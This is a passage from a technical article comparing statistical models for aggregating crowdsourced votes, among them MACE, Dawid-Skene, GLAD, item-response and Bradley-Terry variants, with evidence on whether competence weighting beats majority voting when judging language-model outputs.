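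Other implementations use different settings, so the same votes can produce different weights in different programs. Toloka's *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.mace.MACE*, part of a Python library for crowdsourced data, has the same numbers of restarts and rounds but a larger smoothing constant for plain EM. Potato's *MACE Annotator Competence Estimation* describes a version built into a tool for collecting votes. This version updates the competences after every ten new votes. It uses only items with at least three votes, but starts with as few as five such items, when the estimates can be little better than noise. Its prior on guessing patterns has a default parameter of 0.5 instead of 10, so the rater with 20 guesses for "left" would get a ξ of about 0.98 instead of 0.75.

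Potato and dirkhovy's repository suggest that a competence below 0.5 may indicate a spammer. On a subjective criterion, that rule would often be wrong. It would flag most of the people in the persuasion study, including many who passed both attention checks. It is more useful for an organiser to compare each rater with the others on the same task, and then read some of the items on which the low scorers disagreed.

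## Which other models weight raters, and which suit pairwise comparisons?

MACE models each rater's competence and guessing pattern, treats all items as equally difficult, and labels each item separately. Some alternatives model the raters or the items in more detail, which requires more votes. Others score the outputs, or the language models that wrote them, so votes on one pair also provide evidence about other pairs.

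### Confusion matrices

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates from patient records that contain conflicting answers to the same question, when nobody knows which answer is right. They fitted their model with expectation maximisation, as MACE does, and called the algorithm "slow but sure". The model gives every rater a confusion matrix, which lists how often the rater gives each answer for each true label. It also estimates how common each label is, whereas MACE assumes by default that all labels are equally common.

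Here is an invented rater who compares two outputs and may mark a tie:

| True label | Votes "first" | Votes "second" | Votes "tie" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First is better | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Second is better | 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Tie | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

This rater almost never picks the wrong winner but picks a winner in most true ties. A vote for "first" therefore multiplies the odds of "first" against "second" by 0.85/0.02 = 42.5, but the odds of "first" against "tie" by only 2.1. In MACE the two factors must be equal, because a guess doesn't depend on the item. If two such raters pick opposite winners and all labels are equally common, the most likely label is a tie, with a probability of 0.82, although neither rater voted for one. With its default settings, MACE never gives the highest probability to a label that nobody chose.

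Real raters have uneven error patterns too. Paun and colleagues fitted the model to Phrase Detectives, an online game in which players classify phrases. One reliable player mistook phrases that describe a property for phrases that introduce something new 21 percent of the time, but made the opposite mistake only 1 percent of the time. Another player, who admitted to spamming, answered "new" at least 92 percent of the time whatever the true label was. The rows of that player's matrix are nearly identical, so that player's votes provide little evidence for any label.

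With only two labels, a confusion matrix has two free numbers, the same as MACE. Unlike MACE, Dawid and Skene's model lets a rater be wrong more often than right, and then reverses that rater's votes. This helps if someone misread the instructions and chose the worse output every time. It works badly for the two camps described earlier, because the model would count every vote for a shorter output as evidence for the longer one.

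When ties are allowed, the matrix has six free numbers per rater and MACE has three. If a rater has cast 20 votes and one item in ten is a true tie, the whole bottom row is estimated from about two votes. The model also fits equally well if the analyst swaps two labels throughout, along with the matching rows of every matrix. Starting the fit from the majority vote usually avoids swapped labels. Paun and colleagues instead matched the labels to a few items with known answers.

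### Item difficulty

Neither Dawid and Skene's model nor MACE accounts for item difficulty. In *Whose Vote Should Count More*, Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009) proposed GLAD, a model developed for image labelling that estimates each item's difficulty as well as each rater's ability. A rater is correct with probability σ(ability × ease), where ease is always positive and σ is the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry model. An ability of 0 means the rater is guessing, and a negative ability means the rater chooses the wrong label more often than not.

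Psychologists who design exams use item-response models, which subtract difficulty instead of multiplying by ease. The simplest gives the probability of a correct answer as σ(θ − β), where θ is the person's ability and β is the question's difficulty. Unlike the competence in MACE, θ can be any number. Exam designers know the right answers, but Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026) fitted these models to votes without knowing them, by alternating between estimating the labels and estimating the abilities and difficulties (*Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*).

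The two formulas differ most on hard items. The table gives the probability that a rater is correct:

| Item | Ability 2 | Ability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GLAD, easy (ease 2) | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| GLAD, hard (ease 0.1) | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Item-response, easy (β = −1) | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Item-response, hard (β = 3) | 0.27 | 0.08 |

GLAD puts every rater's accuracy near 50% on a hard item, which suits two goldfish poems of nearly equal quality. In the item-response model, most raters are wrong on a hard item, which suits a pair in which the more fluent output contains a factual error that few people notice. To keep accuracy from falling below chance, an analyst can add a guessing floor, c + (1 − c)σ(θ − β). With c = 0.5, the two probabilities in the bottom row become 0.63 and 0.54. Wullschleger and colleagues used a prior that puts the average floor at 0.2, which is too low for a choice between two outputs.

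The formulas also weight votes differently. When the two labels are equally common, a vote's weight in GLAD is the rater's ability times the item's ease. Ease is the same for every vote on an item, so it affects how certain the label is, but it can change which label wins only indirectly, by changing the estimated abilities. In the item-response model, the weight is the rater's ability minus the item's difficulty (θ − β), so difficulty can change the winner directly. Suppose a rater with ability 3 disagrees with two raters who each have ability 1. On an easy item with β = −2, the majority wins 6 to 5. On a harder item with β = 0, the abler rater wins 3 to 2.

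GLAD and the item-response models need many votes on each item because they estimate at least one extra number per item. Wullschleger and colleagues compared their estimates with those from models given the correct answers, using six datasets of labelled images, music and text. The ability estimates matched well on every dataset except one with only three votes per item. Difficulty was harder to recover, and the guessing floor was the hardest. Paun and colleagues fitted difficulty models to three datasets with ten votes per item, but found the Phrase Detectives data too sparse. That dataset has about seven votes per item, compared with four in MultiPref, and many of its players had voted only a few times.

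### Raters with few votes

A hierarchical model assumes that raters come from a population and estimates the average and spread of that population as well as each individual rater. It pulls the estimate for each rater toward the average, most strongly for raters with few votes.

Suppose raters are right 80 percent of the time on average, and the model gives this average the same influence as 20 votes, 16 of them correct. If a rater has been right on two of five items, their estimated accuracy is (2 + 16)/(5 + 20) = 0.72 instead of 0.40. For a rater who has been right on 80 of 200 items, it is (80 + 16)/(200 + 20) = 0.44. MACE and the basic Dawid-Skene model also use priors, but the analyst sets them in advance. A hierarchical model uses the data to estimate how strongly to move each rater's estimate toward the average, and moves it more when raters are more alike. It can also make predictions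 about a rater who hasn't voted yet.

Paun and colleagues describe two hierarchical versions of Dawid and Skene's model, in which raters' abilities vary around a shared average. One of them also subtracts item difficulty from each rater's abilities. The shared average helped or did no harm on most of their datasets, but models without it did better on data from the game Phrase Detectives. A few very good players had cast most of the votes there and many weaker players had cast the rest, so a single average described neither group well. An analyst of MultiPref could avoid this problem by estimating separate averages for crowdworkers and experts.

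### Scores instead of labels

All the models so far assume that each item has a true label, and they treat each item separately even when the same output appears in several. The Bradley-Terry model instead gives each output a score. Under this model, an output that scores two points more than its rival wins 88 percent of the votes, and the other 12 percent aren't errors. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a document that most users prefer but some sincere users don't.

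Scores also predict the results of comparisons that nobody has made. If A is one point above B, and B is one point above C, then A should beat C 88 percent of the time. This requires outputs to recur in different pairs, so that a chain of comparisons connects them all. An output that has won every comparison would get an infinite score. One remedy is to add an imaginary output that wins once and loses once against every real one.

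A Bradley-Terry model doesn't require raters to judge the same pairs. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a collection in which each pair of arguments has a vote from only one crowdworker. Alpha can't be calculated from those votes, but the model can still rank the arguments because each one appears in several pairs.

The model can also allow for ties. In the version by Rao and Kupper (1967), an output that is d points ahead wins with probability σ(d − t), the other output wins with probability σ(−d − t), and otherwise the two tie. With t = 0.5, about 24 percent of votes are ties when the outputs have equal scores, and about 11 percent when they are two points apart. A tie is then evidence that two outputs are close, and the analyst doesn't need to decide whether it's the true label.

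### Reversed votes and flatter curves

The plain Bradley-Terry model treats all raters alike. In 2013, Chen and colleagues proposed Crowd-BT, in which a rater votes according to the scores with probability η and reverses the preference with probability 1 − η:

P(i beats j) = η σ(s_i − s_j) + (1 − η) σ(s_j − s_i).

The other approach gives each rater a slope, γ, which sets how sensitive the rater is to a difference in scores:

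P(i beats j) = σ(γ(s_i − s_j)).

The formulas can agree at one score difference and disagree at others:

| Score difference | Crowd-BT, η = 0.8 | Slope, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

In Crowd-BT, a rater with a reliability of 0.8 chooses the worse output at least 20 percent of the time, even when that output is garbled. This describes someone who sometimes clicks without reading. In models that give each rater a slope, a rater with a low slope gets obvious pairs right but has trouble with close ones, like someone who reads everything but misses fine distinctions. Organisers can tell the two kinds of rater apart by including some obvious pairs.

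The slope model is more sensitive to misclicks than Crowd-BT. At a difference of four points, a rater with a slope of 1 should choose the worse output only 1.8 percent of the time, so one such vote lowers the estimated slope considerably. Crowd-BT with η = 0.9 gives the same vote a probability of 11 percent.

In the persuasion study by Bamberger and colleagues, 94 percent of participants passed both attention checks, but they agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance on the real arguments. If everyone had the same η, it would have to be at least 0.97 for so many people to pass, so frequent reversals can't explain the low agreement. Low slopes or arguments of nearly equal quality could explain it, but the slope model can't distinguish between them, because halving every slope has the same effect as halving every score difference.

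For this reason, the analyst has to fix the scale. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) applies the slope model to automated judges, making the scores add up to zero and the geometric mean of the slopes equal 1. A slope of 0.5 then means that a rater is half as sensitive as is typical for that group, so slopes from different studies can't be compared. If all the outputs have the same score, nobody can estimate the slopes, because every rater votes at random whatever their slope. Closely matched outputs therefore provide little evidence about the raters.

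Ignoring differences between raters' slopes distorts the scores. Suppose half the votes come from raters with a slope of 2 and half from raters with a slope of 0.5, and A scores one point above B, which scores one point above C. A then beats B with 75 percent of the votes, B beats C with 75 percent, and A beats C with 86 percent. On the plain Bradley-Terry curve, 75 percent corresponds to a difference of about 1.1 points and 86 percent to about 1.8. The two smaller differences add up to 2.2 rather than 1.8, so no set of plain Bradley-Terry scores fits all three results.

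In simulations by Xu and colleagues, the plain model's 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true scores less than 95 percent of the time. More votes made this worse, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong values. However, if the same mix of raters judges every pair equally often, better outputs still win more votes overall, and with enough votes the plain model ranks them correctly.

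Neither formula describes a rater who favours one side of the screen. Bugakova and colleagues point out that Crowd-BT gives such a rater an η near 0.5 and learns nothing from their votes. Their own model, factorBT, assumes that each rater judges the outputs on some votes and follows an irrelevant feature, such as position, on the others. Suppose a rater judges the outputs on 30 percent of votes and picks the left one on 95 percent of the rest. If the outputs are two points apart, a vote for the left output raises the odds in its favour by a factor of 1.3, and a vote for the right output by a factor of 4.2. Crowd-BT would use a factor of about 1.6 for both.

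Unlike MACE, factorBT can use a rater's habit of favouring one side even when each rater sees the outputs in a new random order, provided the organisers recorded that order.

### A Bayesian model with rater quality

Aczel and colleagues assume that a rater follows the Bradley-Terry model with probability q and otherwise tosses a coin:

P(i beats j) = q σ(s_i − s_j) + (1 − q)/2.

This is almost the same formula as Crowd-BT. A coin toss reverses the preference half the time, so a q of 0.6 gives the same probabilities as an η of 0.8. But q can't be negative, so the model gives no weight to a rater who usually reverses the preference, while Crowd-BT reverses that rater's votes.

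The algorithm estimates q much as MACE estimates competence, from the probability that each vote was a real judgement and not a coin toss. If q is 0.6, that probability is 0.73 for a vote that had an 88 percent chance under the current scores and 0.26 for one that had a 12 percent chance. The algorithm also updates each output's score, weighting every win by the probability that the vote was a real judgement. These updates never make the overall fit worse, but they may not reach the best solution.

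The prior on q is Beta(10, 2). Its mean is 0.83, so unlike MACE's default prior, it assumes that most raters are careful. If a rater has cast 30 votes and the probabilities add up to 15, the estimate of q is (15 + 9)/(30 + 10) = 0.6, compared with 15/30 = 0.5 without the prior.

To test the model, Aczel and colleagues drew new samples of raters from each dataset, usually 10,000 times, and counted how often each method put the same item first as a reference ranking did. They compared it with a Bayesian version of plain Bradley-Terry and with an existing implementation of Crowd-BT. These are some of the results:

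| Dataset | Plain | Crowd-BT | Aczel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| HUMAINE (chat models) | 97.4% | 82.7% | 98.5% |
| MT-Bench (chat models) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Compressed images, screened raters | 98.9% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Compressed images, unscreened raters | 23.6% | 32.4% | 61.4% |
| Compressed images, all raters | 75.3% | 85.5% | 99.3% |

The model helped most when there were many unreliable raters. It made little or no difference on the two sets of chat comparisons, which are closest to the subjective criteria discussed here. In the image study, raters chose the picture that looked more like an original, which leaves less room for taste. Screening raters also helped more than using the model. Plain Bradley-Terry with the 50 screened raters found the reference winner far more often than the new model did with the 62 unscreened raters.

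The gain was mostly in identifying the top item. On the image data from all raters, the three methods' full rankings all had a correlation of about 0.92 with the reference. Some of the gain could have come from a different prior. When Aczel and colleagues used a stronger prior on the scores, plain Bradley-Terry went from 77 to 99.5 percent on the same image data, although its full ranking became slightly less accurate.

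Crowd-BT's formula is so similar that its weaker results probably come from how the software fitted it. Aczel and colleagues suggest that it did poorly on the image data because most raters had made fewer than 40 comparisons. Their model did no better than the plain one when there were few raters or each rater cast few votes.

Aczel and Theis declare that they worked for Mabyduck while doing this research. The company offers ranking and rater evaluation based on Bradley-Terry models, and it paid for the image study, which produced the largest gains.

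### When every prompt has new outputs

In a typical study of language models, each output appears in only one or two pairs, but the same models appear throughout. An analyst can score the models instead of the outputs, but this provides much weaker evidence about the raters. Suppose model A writes the better output for 60 percent of prompts. A perfect rater will vote for A 60 percent of the time and a rater who guesses at random will do so 50 percent of the time, so it takes about 100 votes from each to tell them apart with reasonable confidence. If several people judge the same items, a careful rater might match the majority 80 percent of the time, and about a dozen votes are enough to tell that rater from one who guesses.

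Another option is to collect several outputs per prompt and score each prompt's outputs separately, while assuming that a rater behaves the same way on every prompt. Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues did this in *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) with 57 questions about ambiguous psychiatric cases and paperwork. Eight clinicians rated five possible answers per question on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers turned each set of ratings into pairwise comparisons, dropped the ties, and fitted a Bradley-Terry model with a slope and an offset for each clinician. The slope describes how sharply a clinician separates good answers from bad ones.

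Lamparth and colleagues assumed that most differences between the clinicians were legitimate, since some experts accept more answers than others. They used the slopes to allow for these differences and did not treat a low slope as a sign of incompetence. The mathematics is the same under either interpretation.

### Adding scores from another model

*Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines rankings from human votes, which have no natural scale, with scores from an automated model, which have a scale but may put outputs in the wrong order. The method first ranks the outputs with a rater-slope model, then changes the automated scores as little as possible to fit that order. If people rank four outputs from worst to best and a model scores them 2, 5, 4 and 7, the scores become 2, 4.5, 4.5 and 7. The method treats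 the human order as certain, even where the votes barely separate two outputs.

Xie and colleagues also prove that when raters differ in reliability, estimating their slopes gives more precise scores in large samples than treating them all alike. The proof assumes the slope model is correct. On both partly simulated and real data, the combined method was more accurate than human judgements or automated scores alone. They designed it for quantities that exist but are hard to observe, such as how tiring a delivery route is, and they exclude problems where the aim is to satisfy individual preferences. It therefore suits a criterion like factual accuracy better than one like creativity.

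*Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies the rater-slope model to panels of automated judges, as Xu and colleagues do. It divides the score difference by a number for each judge, which is equivalent to multiplying it by a slope.

### Choosing a model

The choice of model depends mainly on whether the analyst needs a label for each item or a ranking, and on how much the raters' items and the compared outputs overlap.

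| Target | Do raters share items? | Do outputs recur? | Suitable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A label per item | Yes, with many votes per rater | Not needed | MACE, or Dawid-Skene if raters confuse particular labels, such as ties and narrow wins |
| A label per item | Yes, but many raters cast few votes | Not needed | Hierarchical Dawid-Skene, with separate averages for distinct groups |
| A label per item, allowing for difficulty | Yes, with about ten or more votes per item | Not needed | GLAD for close calls, or an item-response model for errors that most raters miss |
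| A label per item | No | No | None of these; use control questions to check raters |
| A ranking of outputs | Not needed | Yes, in many pairs | Bradley-Terry; add rater quality or slopes if raters differ and each has cast dozens of votes |
| A ranking of language models | Not needed | Only the models recur | Bradley-Terry; add rater quality only with many votes per rater, about 100 or more if the models are close |
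| A ranking of several outputs for each prompt | Yes | Within each prompt | Separate Bradley-Terry scores for each prompt, with one slope per rater across all prompts |

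## Does competence weighting beat majority voting?

On tasks with known answers, models that weight raters by competence usually do slightly better than majority voting. The gain is large only when many raters guess, or when each item has few votes and many possible labels. Preferences have no correct answers to check against, so the evidence for weighting votes on model outputs is indirect.

### Tests with an answer key

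Hovy and colleagues tested MACE on three sets of votes from Mechanical Turk, each with ten votes per item and answers from experts. Workers judged whether one text followed from another (textual entailment), how two events were related in time, or which sense of a word a passage used. MACE labelled 93 percent of the entailment items correctly and majority voting 90 percent, a difference of about 24 items out of 800. On the temporal items, MACE scored 94 percent and majority voting 93 percent, a difference of about five items out of 462. Both methods scored 99 percent on word senses, because almost every worker had answered correctly. Paun and colleagues repeated these tests with their own software and found the same gap on entailment, but majority voting also reached 94 percent on the temporal items.

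The gap was wider on the Phrase Detectives data, which cover 5,892 phrases, 294 players and four labels. Dawid and Skene's model labelled 94 percent of the phrases correctly, MACE 93 percent and majority voting 88 percent. The methods differed even more on macro F, which was 0.87 for Dawid and Skene's model, 0.83 for MACE and 0.73 for majority voting. Macro F combines precision (the share of items given a label that were given it correctly) and recall (the share of items that should have the label that were given it) for each label, then averages over the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

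Majority voting had lower recall than MACE (0.63 against 0.84) but higher precision. Careless players who kept answering "new", the most common label, probably outvoted the players who had recognised a rare one. When an analyst randomly assigns two outputs to sides and records which side won, neither side is a rare label, so weighting could have this advantage only for ties.

Wullschleger and colleagues published a broader comparison in November 2026. The table gives F1, which again combines precision and recall, but here common labels count for more than rare ones:

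| Task | Labels | Votes per item | Majority vote | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music genres | 10 | 4.2 | 0.694 | 0.798 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 2 | 5.6 | 0.889 | 0.916 |
| Photos of lookalike animals | 15 | 5.0 | 0.812 | 0.823 |
| Textual entailment | 2 | 10 | 0.917 | 0.922 |
| Small photos, many votes | 10 | 51 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| Small photos, few votes | 10 | 3 | 0.912 | 0.911 |

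MACE made a large difference only for music genres. The average worker labelled genres correctly 73 percent of the time, but the majority label was correct only 70 percent of the time, which suggests that the less accurate workers cast more of the votes. With about four votes per item and ten genres to choose from, many items must also have had no clear winner, and competence weights settle those cases.

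Competence weighting beat majority voting on entailment by half a percentage point, which is within the margin of error. Hovy and colleagues had found a gain of three points on mostly the same items. Majority voting's score also differed, rising from 0.90 in their study to 0.92 in the later one. Ten votes on a yes-or-no question can split five to five, so how the two teams broke ties may explain part of the difference.

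In *Truth Inference at Scale*, Li, Rubinstein and Cohn (2019) are more sceptical, concluding from 19 datasets that majority voting beats most models when items have five or more votes and most workers are good. Their results only partly support this. Majority voting had a mean accuracy of 82.0 percent, and seven of the nine earlier models they tested did better, by between 0.9 and 1.6 percentage points. But the models lost to majority voting on some datasets, and only GLAD, which allows for item difficulty, beat it consistently enough to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

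Li and colleagues did not test MACE. The most similar model they tested, ZenCrowd, gives each worker a single accuracy and scored 82.9 percent. Dawid and Skene's model scored 83.1 percent. Models with confusion matrices did well where workers were much better at recognising one label than another, as when they looked for ducks in photos of birds. These models did worse where workers had cast too few votes on some labels to fill in the matrix.

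These four studies share data, so they provide less evidence than four independent studies would. All four use the entailment votes, and the two later ones also use the music and film votes.

Weighting can also improve an item's probabilities without changing its label. Wullschleger and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probabilities and the correct answers, where lower is better. On the photos with three votes each, MACE and majority voting were equally accurate, but MACE's Brier score was 0.135, compared with 0.164 for the plain vote shares. MACE had the better score on five of the six datasets. Better probabilities help an analyst decide which labels to check by hand.

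### Simulated spammers and biased raters

To see what happens with worse raters, Hovy and colleagues created 100 artificial items and 20 artificial raters, with ten votes on each item. Good raters were right 95 percent of the time. The rest either answered at random or always chose the first label. They varied the number of good raters from none to ten and averaged the results over ten runs.

MACE needed fewer good raters than majority voting to recover most of the labels. Random voters were easier for it to handle than voters who always chose the first label, probably because those who always chose the first label agree with each other. When most raters were bad, the version with priors did worse than plain EM because its priors didn't suit such a group.

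Wullschleger and colleagues found a similar pattern when they replaced all the votes of up to half the raters in the animal data with random ones. A few random voters did little harm to any method, but the models' advantage over majority voting grew with the number of random voters.

In *STABLEVAL*, Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026) simulated raters with more specific faults. Some were too strict, some too lenient, and some adversarial. They rated outputs from six imaginary AI systems, and each output was incorrect, partly correct or correct. The task was to estimate each system's average score on a scale from 0 to 1.

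STABLEVAL, their own method, fits confusion matrices as Dawid and Skene did, but doesn't commit to the most likely label. An output that is 70 percent likely to be correct and 30 percent likely to be partly correct gets a credit of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. The table gives the typical error in a system's score, calculated as the square root of the mean squared error that they report:

| Simulated raters | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | STABLEVAL |
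|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial raters | 0.045 | 0.037 | 0.045 |
| 40% adversarial | 0.092 | 0.059 | 0.074 |
| 40% strict | 0.060 | 0.041 | 0.051 |
| 40% lenient | 0.067 | 0.043 | 0.053 |

Dawid and Skene's model was the most accurate in every setting. STABLEVAL beat majority voting when many raters were biased or adversarial, but did worse with three votes per item, where its typical error was 0.076, compared with 0.069 for majority voting. Even with 40 percent adversarial raters, majority voting ranked the systems with 98.8 percent accuracy, so those raters mainly distorted the systems' scores, not their order.

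Simulations like these favour the models, because every item has a true label and the faulty raters behave in ways the models can represent. Large numbers of adversarial raters are also unusual in practice. Li and colleagues point out that crowdsourcing platforms use raters' work history to filter most of them out.

### When weighting changes the label

The small gains on real data make sense, because weighting matters only when it changes the winner. With three votes on two outputs, it changes a two-to-one result only if the lone rater's weight exceeds the combined weight of the other two. The table compares the two rules for several imaginary panels. It assumes that the raters err independently, that the weights are based on their exact competences, and that a coin toss settles ties.

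| Competences of the raters | Majority vote | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| 0.95, 0.6, 0.5 | 94.1% | 97.5% |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 | 93.5% | 96.9% |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0, 0, 0 | 83.8% | 95.0% |

The top row shows Dana, Emil and Farah from the earlier example, for whom both rules return the same label on every item. In the second panel, the best rater outweighs the other two combined, so the weighted vote follows that person. It overturns the majority on 6.4 percent of items and is right in about three quarters of those cases.

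The third panel adds a rater with a competence of 0.5 to Dana's group. Majority voting becomes less accurate, because the new rater turns some correct two-to-one results into ties. Weighting breaks those ties in favour of the better raters and becomes slightly more accurate. Hovy and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data: majority voting often stopped improving or got worse when they went from an odd to an even number of raters. MultiPref has four votes per item, so an analyst who needs a label for each item might gain most from weighting on the two-to-two splits.

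The last panel has three raters who guess and two good raters. Under majority rule, the guessers often outvote the good raters, which is why weighting does so well in simulations with many spammers. If all raters are equally competent, weighting and majority voting give the same result for any number of votes.

Models have to estimate the competences, and errors in the estimates can make weighting worse than majority voting. Suppose three raters are each right 85 percent of the time. Their majority is right on 93.9 percent of items. If each has cast only 20 votes, one might get 19 right while the others get 16 and 15. Even with an answer key, the estimated competences would be 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, with weights of 2.94, 1.39 and 1.10. The first rater would always outvote the other two combined, so accuracy on new items would fall to 85 percent. MACE has no answer key, so its estimates from 20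 votes would be even less certain.

A suitable prior reduces this risk. If the analyst adds 20 imaginary votes for each rater, 17 of them correct, the competences become 0.8, 0.65 and 0.6, and the first rater can no longer outvote the others.

Li and colleagues found the same effect in their own model, which weights each rater by the inverse of an estimated error rate. Its accuracy across the 19 datasets rose steeply as they increased the prior to about ten imaginary votes per rater, then levelled off. They also set a minimum weight for every rater. With both precautions, the model reached 83.5 percent accuracy, matching the best earlier model, and beat majority voting more consistently than any other model they tested.

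No weighting scheme can correct an error that nearly all raters share. In *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*, He, Huang and colleagues (2024) had 415 workers sort 3,177 segments of scientific abstracts into five categories. They collected 20 votes per segment on each of two versions of the voting page. They tried eight ways of combining the votes, including majority voting and MACE, and the best result was 81.5 percent correct. Twenty votes average out most independent errors, so workers probably shared many of the remaining mistakes.

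GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, labelled 83.6 percent of the same segments correctly and did better than the workers on every category except findings. When the researchers added its labels to the votes from the more advanced page, two of the eight methods reached 87.0 and 87.5 percent accuracy. Adding a voter with different weaknesses helped more than weighting the same workers' votes another way would have.

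### Filtering raters by their score

Some researchers use competence scores to exclude raters instead of weighting them. Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, asked 276 workers to compare summaries and rate, from 1 to 5, how much of the information in one also appeared in the other. There were 30 tasks, each with four summaries to compare with a reference, and 20 workers did each task. Alpha was only 0.08. The researchers then ran MACE and kept only workers above a threshold:

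| Minimum competence | Workers kept | Tasks with any workers left | Workers per task | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 30 | 20 | 0.080 |
| 0.5 | 19.2% | 30 | 2.4 | 0.380 |
| 0.6 | 15.9% | 27 | 1.9 | 0.472 |
| 0.7 | 7.6% | 18 | 1.2 | 0.754 |

The apparent large improvement in alpha, to 0.754, is based on very little data. If the average of 1.2 workers refers to the 18 remaining tasks, at most about four of those tasks had a second worker, and alpha can be calculated only from those. The average worker had also done only about two tasks, which is a weak basis for a competence score.

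The rise in alpha is also partly circular. MACE gives high scores to raters who agree with each other, so the raters it selects will agree more on the votes used to select them. Hovy and colleagues also warn that such filtering has no natural stopping point, since each removal raises agreement until one rater is left. An analyst who still wants to filter should choose the raters using half of the items and calculate alpha on the other half.

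Zhang, Mille and colleagues checked the selected workers against experts on 50 questions. The correlation was 0.10, with a margin of error from −0.56 to 0.69, so the filter may have improved the ratings, worsened them or had no effect. Agreement was higher when they screened workers in advance. Eight workers who passed a qualification test and an hour-long trial reached an alpha of 0.534 on all 30 tasks, but their correlation with the experts was 0.03 and just as uncertain.

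MACE's score is still better than simple agreement for ranking raters, for example to decide whose votes to read first. On the three Mechanical Turk tasks, Hovy and colleagues found that MACE's score had a correlation of at least 0.9 with raters' true accuracy, compared with 0.73 to 0.81 for each rater's average agreement with the others. Cohen's kappa was less dependable, with a correlation of only 0.13 on the word-sense task, where nearly all workers gave the same few answers.

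The evidence for filtering items is stronger than for filtering raters when there is an answer key. Hovy and colleagues raised MACE's accuracy from 93 to 96 percent on entailment and from 94 to 97 percent on temporal relations by leaving out the 10 percent of items with the least certain MACE labels. Requiring a larger majority also raised accuracy, but by less, and it excluded more items.

### Testing the models on preferences

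In most of these tests, experts could agree on the correct answers well enough to score the methods. For a criterion such as creativity, an expert's label is another vote, so it can't serve as an answer key. There are three substitutes for an answer key, but none can establish that a preference label is correct.

One way to test a model of raters is to hide some votes, fit the model to the rest, and check how much probability it gives to the hidden ones. Paun and colleagues hid a fifth of each rater's votes at a time, so the model had evidence about every rater. They left out majority voting because it doesn't give probabilities, but they included a model that treats all raters as identical. On the entailment data, that model gave the hidden votes a geometric average probability of about 0.55, compared with 0.62 for MACE (both calculated from the published log scores). The raters therefore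 differed in ways that MACE could detect.

Modelling each rater separately can make predictions worse. On the word-sense data, which had only 177 items, Dawid and Skene's model gave hidden votes an average probability of 0.89, while the model that treats all raters as identical gave them 0.93. Dawid and Skene's model did worse because it had fitted coincidences in the votes. Both models labelled 99 percent of the items correctly, so checking their labels against the answer key wouldn't have revealed the problem.

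This test works unchanged on preference votes, and it can reveal that a model's assumptions are wrong. In the earlier example of two camps with opposite tastes in length, MACE would predict the minority's votes badly, while a model that recorded each person's taste would predict every vote. But good predictions don't justify using a model's labels, since this example has no true winner for a label to identify.

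An analyst can combine the first panel's votes under both rules, then check which result better matches the votes of a second panel of new people. The second panel only needs to vote on items where the two rules pick different winners, since the other items don't help compare them. Suppose weighting changes 100 labels out of 2,000 and the second panel prefers the weighted label on 60 of them. With the margin of error, that preference rate ranges from roughly 50 to 70 percent, which is weak evidence in favour of weighting.

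The choice of the second panel largely determines what the test measures. If most raters overlook a factual error in a fluent output, a new panel from the same pool will probably overlook it too and side with the majority, even when the competence model correctly gave more weight to the one careful reader. A panel of fact-checkers would catch the error. For matters of taste, the panel should come from the people whose preferences the researcher wants to know.

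A second panel can also test a method's probabilities. In the earlier example with 30 votes against 20, MACE gave the winner a probability of almost 1. If the second panel splits the same way, that probability has a Brier score of 0.40 as a forecast of the new votes. The simple vote share, 60 percent, scores 0.24. Lower scores are better, so the vote share is the better forecast here, although both methods pick the same winner.

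Bonagiri and colleagues tested the stability of system rankings by repeatedly removing some of the raters at random and recording how much the ranking changed. One of their datasets was MT-Bench, which consists of real preference votes on six chat models. The average standard deviation of a model's rank there was 0.26 places with majority voting, 0.22 with Dawid and Skene's model and 0.20 with STABLEVAL. With all raters included, majority voting and STABLEVAL gave the same ranking.

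This comparison tests the methods directly on preference votes, but the researchers had to convert the votes first. STABLEVAL needs a correctness level for each output, so they recorded the winner of each comparison as correct, the loser as incorrect and both outputs in a tie as partly correct. That turned 3,355 votes into 6,710 labels. Under this coding, an average answer counts as correct when one rater sees it beside a poor answer and incorrect when another sees it beside an excellent one. The model treats the two raters as disagreeing even though they may agree about all three answers. The estimates of rater quality therefore depend partly on which pairs each rater saw.

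All three methods gave perfectly stable rankings on two other datasets, which had only two systems each. On a small set of medical summaries with two raters, STABLEVAL's rankings were less stable than those from majority voting, with an average standard deviation of 0.59 places compared with 0.50 for majority voting.

Stability is a weak test of accuracy, though it is still desirable because a ranking that depends on which raters were available is of little use. A rule that ignored the votes and listed the models alphabetically would be perfectly stable. A rule that gave all the weight to a few like-minded raters could also be very stable, as long as those raters stayed in the sample.

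## Does a low competence score mean a careless rater or a minority opinion?

A low score can mean either, and MACE doesn't distinguish between them. It estimates competence from agreement, so on a matter of taste a rater may get a low score just for having different preferences from most raters. Wullschleger and colleagues describe the score as the probability that a rater isn't spamming, but that is only true if all careful raters prefer the same output.

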